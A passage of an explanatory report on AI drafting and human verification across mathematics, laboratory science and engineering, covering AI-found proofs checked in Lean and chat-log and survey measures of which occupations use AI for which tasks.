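The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the standard method for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network takes about n³. Decades of work had barely improved on either, so computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could lower these exponents. They used these hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

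The draft came from an internal Anthropic model. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster algorithm for that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input.

The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers, N by D and D by N, when only some of the N² results are needed. For N²/√D results, computing them one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole product takes about N². The new method takes about N²/D^0.063. It repeatedly breaks the product into smaller ones, skips those that don't contribute to any needed result, and saves work by sharing the rest among many results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

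Anthropic gave the two researchers the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. They changed its presentation and some of its parameters, and replaced the model's way of linking it to the original problems with links already known in the literature. They also derived a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute parts of three more conjectures. They had obtained slightly better exponents while working with Claude, but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated, a judgment about clarity that a proof checker can't make.

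After the paper was finished, Anthropic used an internal model to verify its main results in Lean. The researchers' list of formalized results includes the new running times for 3SUM and shortest paths, but not the query version they added. People checked that part in the ordinary way, with help from Claude.

AI has also helped refine proofs. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026), which appeared nine days after the first paper, gives a shorter argument with weaker exponents. In the new proof, each wanted result is the sum of six products shared with other results, minus one product specific to that result. A large group of AI agents explored possible simplifications, while Karingula and Lovett directed the work, judged the proposals and revised the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

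None of this speeds up everyday software yet. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn that the algorithm's hidden constant factors are enormous.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. The conjecture is that if the reading varies and the polynomial's degree is low, at least one switch must noticeably affect the reading, however many switches there are.

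This limits what quantum computers can do. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about its input is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential unread input bit until no remaining bit matters much. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer queries to the input than an ordinary computer needs.

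Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. It later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model.

So the draft and the machine check were finished before outsiders began to study the proof. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read it, sent comments and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself when he announced the result. He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it.

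People also had to explain what the theorem means. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem only rules out a kind of speedup that he and most of his colleagues had never expected, and does not affect quantum algorithms for factoring numbers or simulating chemistry.

In September 2025, Aaronson's view of AI was much more modest. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he said GPT-5 had helped him past one obstacle in a proof after several wrong attempts. He thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

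### Proofs waiting for readers

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case in 2025. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls this proof and two other new manuscripts "raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to work out what the results mean.

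Mathematicians have a growing backlog of such manuscripts. In early November, Aaronson wondered when, if ever, researchers would have time to digest so many solutions to old problems. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the Lean proof at 17.4 million lines, which would take about 600 eight-hour days to read at one line a second. Five days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reported AI proofs of two more central results in theoretical computer science, including the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, 9/4.

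These cases change how the draft-and-refine explanation applies to mathematics. When a proof is verified in Lean, people no longer need to search it for mistakes, but they still need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, identify and simplify the proof's ideas, and decide which questions to ask next. GPT-4's 2023 rating of mathematicians as 100% directly exposed now looks right for many proofs, though the systems that found them ran for days and used much more computing than a chatbot does. Mathematicians still need time to understand a proof, and the cases include no measurements of how much AI reduces that time.

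### Research tasks at AI companies

OpenAI keeps the most detailed records of how AI is used in research. Its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the work of the company's coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The scheme comes from Epoch AI, which modelled it on O\*NET. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help.

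EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October rates below. The last two columns use the time model to show how much of the manual time a researcher could spend on prompting and checking and still finish in half the time.

| Task | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October | Limit if failures are redone by hand | Limit if repairs take half the manual time |
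|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% | 29% | 40% |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | Cannot halve | 23% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | Cannot halve | 18% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% | Cannot halve | 13% |

For a three-hour task, 23% is about 40 minutes, which may be enough time to check a plot or a short script. The limits are probably too strict, because some runs that needed a brief correction also ended well. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

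The rates are also less certain for other reasons. OpenAI sells these agents. Its September analysis used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, relied on estimates of human times, and left out cases with unclear outcomes. If vague requests are more likely to have unclear outcomes, the remaining tasks are easier than average.

Researchers use the agents heavily, which suggests they find them useful. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". More experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries, though. OpenAI notes that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and that computing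 power also limits progress.

The main problem with METR's developer trials was that people refused to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning the model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

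Choosing what to try is harder to automate than carrying out a well-defined task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an automated "research intern" is compatible with this, because OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

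### Hypotheses and experiments

Theoretical physics resembles mathematics up to a point. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces, but physicists lack a complete mathematical definition of it. One approach replaces continuous space and time with a grid, which is difficult because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes how he used GPT-6 Astra to turn an idea for such a definition into a detailed proof. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, which published his account, so it is a favourable case.

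Biologists still have to test AI-generated hypotheses in the laboratory. In early 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses, proposed explanations for how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top answer matched one that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out and had not yet published. The system's input included a 2023 paper in which the group had described part of the mechanism, so some of the reasoning was already done. More importantly, people knew the answer was correct only because the group had already done the experiments.

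In 2025 the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse reported a more complete case, in which its system, Robin, suggested that ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin also proposed the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work on cells. Showing that the drug helps patients would take clinical trials, which usually last years.

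Time spent on experiments limits how much AI can speed up laboratory science. Suppose a biologist spends three months reading, analysing data and writing, and nine months on experiments. If AI cuts the desk work by 80%, the project takes 9.6 months instead of 12, a saving of 20%. If AI also suggests better hypotheses that make a third of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes 6.6 months, a saving of 45%. Using AI to choose experiments can therefore save more time than using it to speed up desk work.

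### Drawings, sites and signatures

For engineering outside software, the best evidence is still the graded tests, in which about 55% of AI's written answers to engineering tasks were usable without changes. Those tests leave out most of the work between a drawing and a finished structure.

A beam shows where the remaining work lies. The greatest bending moment in a simply supported beam under an even load is

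M = wL²/8

where w is the load per metre and L the span. With 10 kilonewtons per metre over six metres, M is 45 kilonewton-metres. A program can verify this arithmetic instantly. But if the wall on site turns out to be seven metres from its neighbour, M is about 61, or 36% more, and the beam may be too weak even though every calculation was correct. An engineer or surveyor has to measure the span, look for damage and find out what the floor will carry. A wrong measurement affects a beam calculation much as a wrong definition affects a Lean proof, but correcting it means visiting the site.

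Some designs must also pass physical tests. Aircraft makers, for example, must show that a wing can withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, often by bending a real one. Simulation can reduce the number of prototypes that fail, but it doesn't shorten the test.

In the United States, a licensed engineer must also sign and seal the plans for most large buildings. The signature is useful only if the engineer has checked the design, as the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City showed. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the drawings without calculating the effect. The collapse killed 114 people, and two engineers lost their Missouri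 licences. AI can produce plausible drawings much faster than the fabricator could, which makes it tempting to approve them without checking the calculations.

### Three ways of verifying a draft

The fields differ in how much human time a check takes and in what it leaves open.

| | Mathematics | Laboratory science | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Proof checker | Experiment | Calculation, physical test and inspection |
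| What limits its speed | Computing | Cells, patients and equipment | Access to the site, prototypes and approvals |
| What it leaves open | Whether the statement is the intended one | Whether the result holds in other conditions | Whether the finished structure matches the design |
| Who answers for the result | The authors | The authors, and the manufacturer for a medicine | The engineer who signs |

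How easily results can be checked also varies within each field. A statistician's simulation can be as quick to check as a program, while a mathematical model of an epidemic needs data from real outbreaks. Chip designers already use software that proves a circuit matches its specification, so part of their work resembles proving theorems, but civil engineers have no comparable software for soil. Computer hardware engineers also score well above civil engineers on the 2023 rubric, which matches this difference even though the rubric has no label for how a result can be verified.

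## What chat logs show about use at work

Documented proofs and company trials show what AI can do with expert attention and plenty of computing power, but most people use it for more ordinary work. Chatbot companies can see what those people ask for, and several have sorted samples of their logs by work task. For these tasks, researchers don't have to guess from a description whether people find AI helpful. However, each log covers only one company's users and rarely shows what job a user has or what happens to the output afterward.

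### How companies match conversations to tasks

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched over four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of all use. Yin and Ogut (2026) explain in *Who Uses AI?* that Anthropic's software places conversations and task descriptions in the same mathematical space, where similar meanings lie close together, and assigns each conversation to the nearest task.

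In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to summarise each conversation, grouped similar summaries, and assigned each group to an occupation and then to one of its tasks. Microsoft matches conversations to broader activities that many occupations share.

All these methods identify the task but not the user's occupation. If a teacher asks for a program to sort exam marks, the conversation will probably count as a programmer's. Anthropic (2026) found signs of such mismatches in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Managers made up 23% of the users who answered its survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing.

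### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) at Anthropic combined these logs with the 2023 rubric to create a measure called observed exposure. It estimates how much of a job consists of tasks that people already do with Claude, with more weight on tasks that Claude does alone.

A task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 work-related uses in the data, which Mouchel and colleagues put at about 0.0025% of traffic, and was labelled directly exposed or tool-dependent in the 2023 ratings. It then scores 1 if all its use is automated, 0.5 if people stay involved every time, and something in between if the use is mixed. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of how much time each one takes.

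Suppose an analyst spends 40% of the week writing reports with Claude's help, 20% on data preparation that Claude does alone, and 40% on interviews without AI. The score is

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.40

If Claude wrote the reports alone, the score would rise to 0.60. An occupation in which AI drafted everything and people refined every draft could not score above 0.50. Massenkoff and McCrory chose this weighting to measure the risk that AI displaces workers, so their ranking understates how much AI helps in jobs where people keep revising its work.

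Technical and clerical jobs again mix at the top of the list. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers score 67%. Because augmentation earns only half credit, programmers could reach 75% only if at least half of the Claude use on their tasks is automated, on average.

At the other end, 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match to Anthropic's data scored above zero. AI may still be able to help with tasks that score zero. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements or the need for human verification can hold back use. Some professionals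 also use other products, such as AI services built for lawyers.

### The gap between 94% and 33%

For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory compare observed exposure of 33% with theoretical exposure of 94%. In the text, they describe the 94% as beta, which gives tool-dependent tasks half weight. In a chart caption, they call it the share of tasks that language models could perform, which suggests that tool-dependent tasks get full weight.

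The caption is probably right. On GPT-4's ratings, the group's average beta is 0.741. Software developers score 0.868 and user support specialists 0.594, so weighting occupations by employment can't produce 94%. Weighting tasks by time could, but only if it sharply raised the scores of most occupations in the group. Office and administrative work has the same problem, since Massenkoff and McCrory give 90% but even payroll clerks have a beta of 0.841. The 94% should therefore be compared with zeta scores, and is misleading beside any score that uses half weight.

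The 94% also appears to count every feasible task in full, while the 33% counts augmented tasks at half. Depending on how much of the use is automated, the tasks people do with Claude take up between 33% and 66% of the group's working time, which is 28 to 61 percentage points below the 94%.

The theoretical ratings predict which kinds of task people bring to Claude. Tasks rated as directly exposed account for 68% of use, although GPT-4 gave only about 14% of all tasks that rating. Tool-dependent tasks account for another 29%, and tasks rated as unexposed for 3%. Part of this pattern is probably due to heavy use of Claude for programming, which the rubric rates as directly exposed.

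The filter therefore discards little of the current use, but it still relies on judgments made in 2023. A task that GPT-4 rated as out of reach would keep its score of zero even if Claude learned to do it, no matter how many people used Claude for it.

Massenkoff and McCrory show arts, science and engineering on the same chart without stating their percentages. Microsoft has published scores for these fields.

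### Microsoft's applicability score

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot that Microsoft has since renamed Copilot, from January to September 2024. Half came from a random sample of all conversations and half from conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each conversation with O\*NET's 332 activities of intermediate breadth and could match it to several.

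The study classified the activities the user wanted help with separately from those Copilot performed. If someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, the user's goal is a repair, but Copilot's action is explaining. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40% of conversations. Users mostly wanted to learn or communicate something, and Copilot mostly explained, taught and provided information.

An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the sample. Its contribution to an occupation's score is the product of three numbers:

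- the completion rate, the share of conversations in which a language model judged that Copilot had completed the user's task
- the scope share, the share in which Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of the activity
- the activity's importance in the occupation, from O\*NET's ratings

If Copilot completes the task in 80% of conversations, has at least moderate scope in 50%, and the activity carries 30% of the occupation's weight, the activity adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the occupation's total. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one total for user goals and another for AI actions, then average the two. They warn that the scores depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold, so comparisons between occupations are more meaningful than the scores themselves.

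Interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians, and sales and customer service representatives are among the highest-scoring occupations. Computer and mathematical work, sales, and office work score highest among the 22 broad groups. The table gives scores for some of the narrower groups.

| Occupations | Applicability score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 |
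| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Mathematical science | 0.32 |
| Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Social scientists | 0.26 |
| Engineers | 0.22 |
| Physical scientists | 0.21 |
| Life scientists | 0.20 |
| Art and design workers | 0.20 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.17 |
| Life, physical and social science technicians | 0.13 |
| Legal support workers | 0.06 |

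Among creative workers, writers score far higher than designers, as they did on the 2023 rubric. Part of the reason is that Copilot did worst at generating images and analysing data, though both have improved a great deal since 2024. Engineers and natural scientists score in the middle, level with waiters and bartenders (0.20).

Some of these scores are hard to believe. Bellhops and concierges rank just above computer occupations, presumably because they spend much of their time answering customers' questions, which a chatbot does well. But a hotel guest who asks a concierge to recommend a restaurant may also want a table booked. Legal support workers score 0.06, though paralegals scored 0.500 in GPT-4's ratings. The scores measure how closely a job's general activities resemble what people do successfully with a chatbot, and that resemblance can be superficial.

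The distinction between user goals and AI actions is more informative about drafting. A high score for AI actions suggests that workers could hand the activity over, while a high score for user goals suggests that AI could help them do it themselves. The scores point more towards handing work over in media and financial occupations, and more towards help in occupations with a lot of physical work. Tomlinson and colleagues also expect people in computing occupations to use AI mainly to improve how they already work. The Claude logs show more automation in programming, but they are newer and come from a product that many people choose for coding.

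The classifications are rough. Two people labelling the same conversation agreed only moderately on the activities (a kappa of 0.51), and GPT-4o agreed with people somewhat less (0.40). In a separate test on other chatbot logs, people agreed even less on whether the AI had completed the task (0.25). Still, the occupation scores correlate at 0.73 with the predictions of Eloundou and colleagues, which supports the broad divide between desk and manual work. The scores correlate only weakly with wages (0.13).

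### Work use of Gemini

Google's log study is the largest. It covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and the interface developers use to connect their own programs to Gemini. Only 14% of the conversational use was for work.

The work people do with Gemini spans 68% of occupations, which employ about 88% of US workers, but in most of them people use it for only a few tasks. In the median occupation with any use, people use it for 21% of tasks. Only 3% of occupations show use in more than three-quarters of their tasks, including software testers, human resources specialists and document management specialists.

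Iscenko and colleagues found that nonroutine cognitive tasks, such as hypothesis testing and creative design, make up about 35% of professional tasks in the economy but almost 65% of work-related interactions with Gemini. This fits the idea that creative and scientific work suits generative AI. But they also found that people used Gemini less for tasks requiring the most expertise than for those requiring low to moderate expertise.

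Google also found that an occupation with 1% higher median earnings has over 2.5% more AI use. Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no link with wages, but they measured how well successful uses of AI match a job's activities, not how much people use it. The results may differ because well-paid workers use AI more often for the same kinds of task.

The study leaves out paid use of the developer interface, Google's office software and its coding product, so it probably understates editing inside documents, programming and use by large firms.

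### Scientists at work with Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI published studies of scientists in November 2026. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the Claude chatbot and 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so its share of Claude Code sessions is about 1.7 times its share of their time.

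A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that writing made up 32% of chatbot sessions. The researchers Anthropic surveyed considered generating ideas and collecting data most important to their results, but used Claude less for both. Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. Use of Claude for the fifth of tasks rated highest was two to four times what the time researchers spend on them would predict. Claude was hardly used for the fifth rated lowest, which includes most physical tasks.

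Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When looking for a research direction, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose one. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

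In one study scientists use AI mainly for analysis, and in the other mainly for reading and writing. This difference may reflect the products as much as the scientists. In both studies AI use centres on desk work, which supports the view that scientific occupations score high on exposure because they involve so much text and code.

### Who drafts and who refines

In the chat logs, people and Gemini both write drafts and both improve them, whereas in the usual account AI writes the draft and a person improves it. Attempts to have Gemini complete a task from start to finish make up less than 10% of its nonroutine cognitive work. People mostly ask it for part of a draft, a review or improvement of existing work, ideas, or information. For example, someone might paste in a report they have finished and ask Gemini to make the wording clearer.

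How much people refine AI drafts depends on the product. In the June edition of the Economic Index, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they asked for different things.

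Those 13 rounds are good evidence that people refine text within a conversation, but the single prompt is weaker evidence that they leave it unedited, because someone may rewrite the article afterwards in a word processor, where Anthropic can't see the changes.

More valuable work seems to involve more human input. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, people took 1.53 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid third, while Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn. Anthropic considers this closer to augmenting workers than to replacing them.

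The line between automation and augmentation is blurry, though. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out, but also if the user sends the result back with feedback, such as a request to make an e-mail more casual. In this article, such a request counts as refinement. The automated share of Claude use therefore includes some drafts that people refined, and observed exposure gives those cases full weight.

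The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This fits the finding that better-paid tasks take more turns, and suggests that ChatGPT's drafts of expert work need more checking. The other two-thirds include requests whose answers the scientists accepted, ignored, or checked without telling ChatGPT.

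*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, so they refine the process as well as individual drafts. Few other firms delegate this much work to AI, but any that did would face the same limit on how much their staff could read.

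Logs also help separate professional creative work from hobbies. More than 80% of the Claude conversations that produce creative writing are personal, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Another 13% are for work, mainly video scripts, screenplays and speeches. For marketing content, the share for work is 80%, and for blog posts and articles it is 81%. The amount of creative writing in a log is therefore a poor measure of how much novelists use AI, but logs give much stronger evidence about commercial writers.

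### Whose work the logs record

Claude's users differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues note that ChatGPT conversations contain more writing and Claude's more code and mathematics, so a ranking of occupations based on either product's conversations partly reflects who chose that product.

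A threshold limits how much heavy use can skew the measure. Once a task has 100 uses, a million more don't raise its observed exposure, although they can change the share of its use that is automated. But a task common among programmers reaches 100 uses far sooner than an equally suitable task in an occupation that rarely uses Claude. Growth in the user base can also push tasks past the threshold without any change in what AI can do.

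Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of conversation data affects research on jobs. They built ten exposure scores that differed only in that data, then estimated the link between exposure and employment with each. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9, and using Claude's business data instead of its consumer data reversed the sign. Reweighting the scores to match the US workforce reduced the estimate by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce.

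They calculated their ten scores by multiplying the 2023 ratings by each occupation's share of conversations. This method is cruder than Anthropic's threshold, so the 93% may overstate the problem with observed exposure. But they also reweighted a published result for observed exposure itself, Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that the US government projects somewhat slower growth for jobs that score higher. Reweighting weakened that link by 45%.

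Reweighting can correct for having too many programmers in the data, but not for the possibility that the lawyers or biologists who use Claude do different tasks from those who don't. Correcting for that would require records of how a representative sample of workers spend their time, matched to the same tasks, which Yin and Ogut say do not exist.

Outsiders can't easily check the companies' classifications either. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often address their own questions. In a pilot that spring, it had let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude use. Microsoft publishes its scores for each activity and occupation, but not the conversations they are based on.

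## What workers report in surveys

Chat logs cover only people who use AI and usually don't record their jobs. Surveys can record people's jobs and include non-users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and calculated the first adoption rates for individual tasks, which lets researchers compare the 2023 predictions with what workers report.

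### Ten tasks for each worker

The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, reached nearly 14,000 workers in its four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker typed in a job title and then saw the ten work activities that O\*NET rates most important for that occupation, such as "Prepare research reports". Bick and colleagues call these activities tasks. Workers ticked the tasks they personally do, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI at work then marked the tasks it regularly helps them with.

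An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for any part of the job. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing that task who use generative AI for it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 45% of all workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024.

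The answers depend somewhat on how the researchers ask. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming tested two question orders. When the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, 79.6% said yes. When it first asked whether they used it, only 11.6% later said they had never heard of it. Some respondents may have denied having heard of it to avoid further questions. Asking about awareness first also lowered reported use, so the researchers raised their 2024 figures by five or six percentage points. People may also overlook AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

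### Where use is highest and lowest

The table lists the five highest adoption rates, and some of the lowest, for occupations and for tasks. It ranks occupations and tasks separately, so an occupation and a task in the same row are not linked.

| Occupation | Use AI at work | Task | Use AI for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | Reading documents for technical information | 61.3% |
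| Information security analysts | 85.4% | Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4% | Designing integrated computer systems | 59.5% |
| Computer programmers | 81.2% | Analysing data for trends | 57.5% |
| Public relations specialists | 80.4% | Keeping up with industry or technology trends | 57.1% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10.4% | Driving trucks or other vehicles | 0% |
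| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | Presenting menus to customers | 0% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% | Recording service or repair work | 0% |

The top four occupations are all computing jobs, but other professions follow closely. Public relations specialists are less than a percentage point behind programmers, and personal financial advisers and chief executives (79.7% each) rank above software developers (78.8%). Reading, analysing data and writing reports, which fill much of a scientist's desk time, rank high in the task list, but these rates cover everyone who does the tasks, and most of them aren't scientists. Public relations specialists are the only occupation in the top ten from the US classification's arts, design and media group.

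Reading documents ranks above writing reports in the survey, which doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which AI drafts and workers refine. The survey also doesn't show who wrote the first draft of those reports, because workers said only that AI helps them. That help could be anything from writing the whole report to tidying the last paragraph.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of workers are in occupations with adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. An occupation can have 87% of its workers using AI when no task has a rate above 61% because workers use it for different tasks. If five tasks each had an adoption rate of 35% and people chose independently, 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, would use AI for at least one of them. If the same people used it for all five, the occupation's rate would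 be 35%.

The top and bottom of the ranking are uncertain because the study includes any occupation or task with at least 20 respondents. If 10% of the people who do a task use AI for it, a sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight. Where the study found no users, the true rate could sometimes be 5% or 10%.

### Arts, science and engineering

Three of the researchers, Bick, Blandin and Deming, also publish quarterly figures for broad occupation groups. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) puts the adoption rate in computer and mathematical occupations at 77.6% in May 2026. For scientists, the table gives the share of working hours in which people actively use AI, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). For arts workers, it gives the share of hours that AI saves, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence,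 Time Savings* (2026).

| Occupation group | Measure | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | Workers using AI | 64.4% | 77.6% (May 2026) |
| Management | Workers using AI | 49.6% | 71.9% (May 2026) |
| Architecture and engineering | Workers using AI | 26.7% | 63.1% (February 2026) |
| Business and financial | Workers using AI | 48.5% | 58.3% (November 2025) |
| Life, physical and social science | Hours spent using AI | 3.9% | 10.1% (May 2026) |
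| Arts, design and media | Hours saved by AI | 3.2% | 2.7% (May 2026) |

The last two rows can't be ranked against the others or against each other, but they give a sense of scale. In a 40-hour week, 10.1% is about four hours. If AI let scientists do twice as much in those hours, the same work would have taken 44 hours without it, a saving of about 9%. That is far below the saving implied by GPT-4's rubric ratings, which classed nearly every task of many scientists as one where AI could halve the time needed.

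Arts workers report time savings of 2.7%, or about an hour a week averaged over users and non-users, which is lower than the 3.5% reported in August 2025. Workers estimate these savings by saying how many more hours they would have needed without AI. The programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own savings, so this figure may also be unreliable.

Each survey wave has only about 3,500 workers, so a group making up 2% of them would have about 70 respondents. With samples that small, a jump like the one Bick and colleagues found for engineers, from 48.2% to 63.1% in one quarter, could be partly chance. The rise over the whole year is too big to be chance.

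### How well exposure scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with six exposure scores. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains; at 100%, adoption would rise exactly in line with the score. Only the rubric's scores are available for individual tasks.

| Exposure score | Variation explained, occupations | Variation explained, tasks |
|---|---|---|
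| Human abilities (Felten and colleagues, 2021) | 52.9% | – |
| Rubric, tool-dependent tasks at full weight (zeta) | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Rubric, half weight (beta) | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Patents (Webb, 2020) | 22.8% | – |
| Rubric, no weight (alpha) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Machine learning (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018) | 0.6% | – |

The study's headline range for occupations, 5% to 53%, leaves out the last row.

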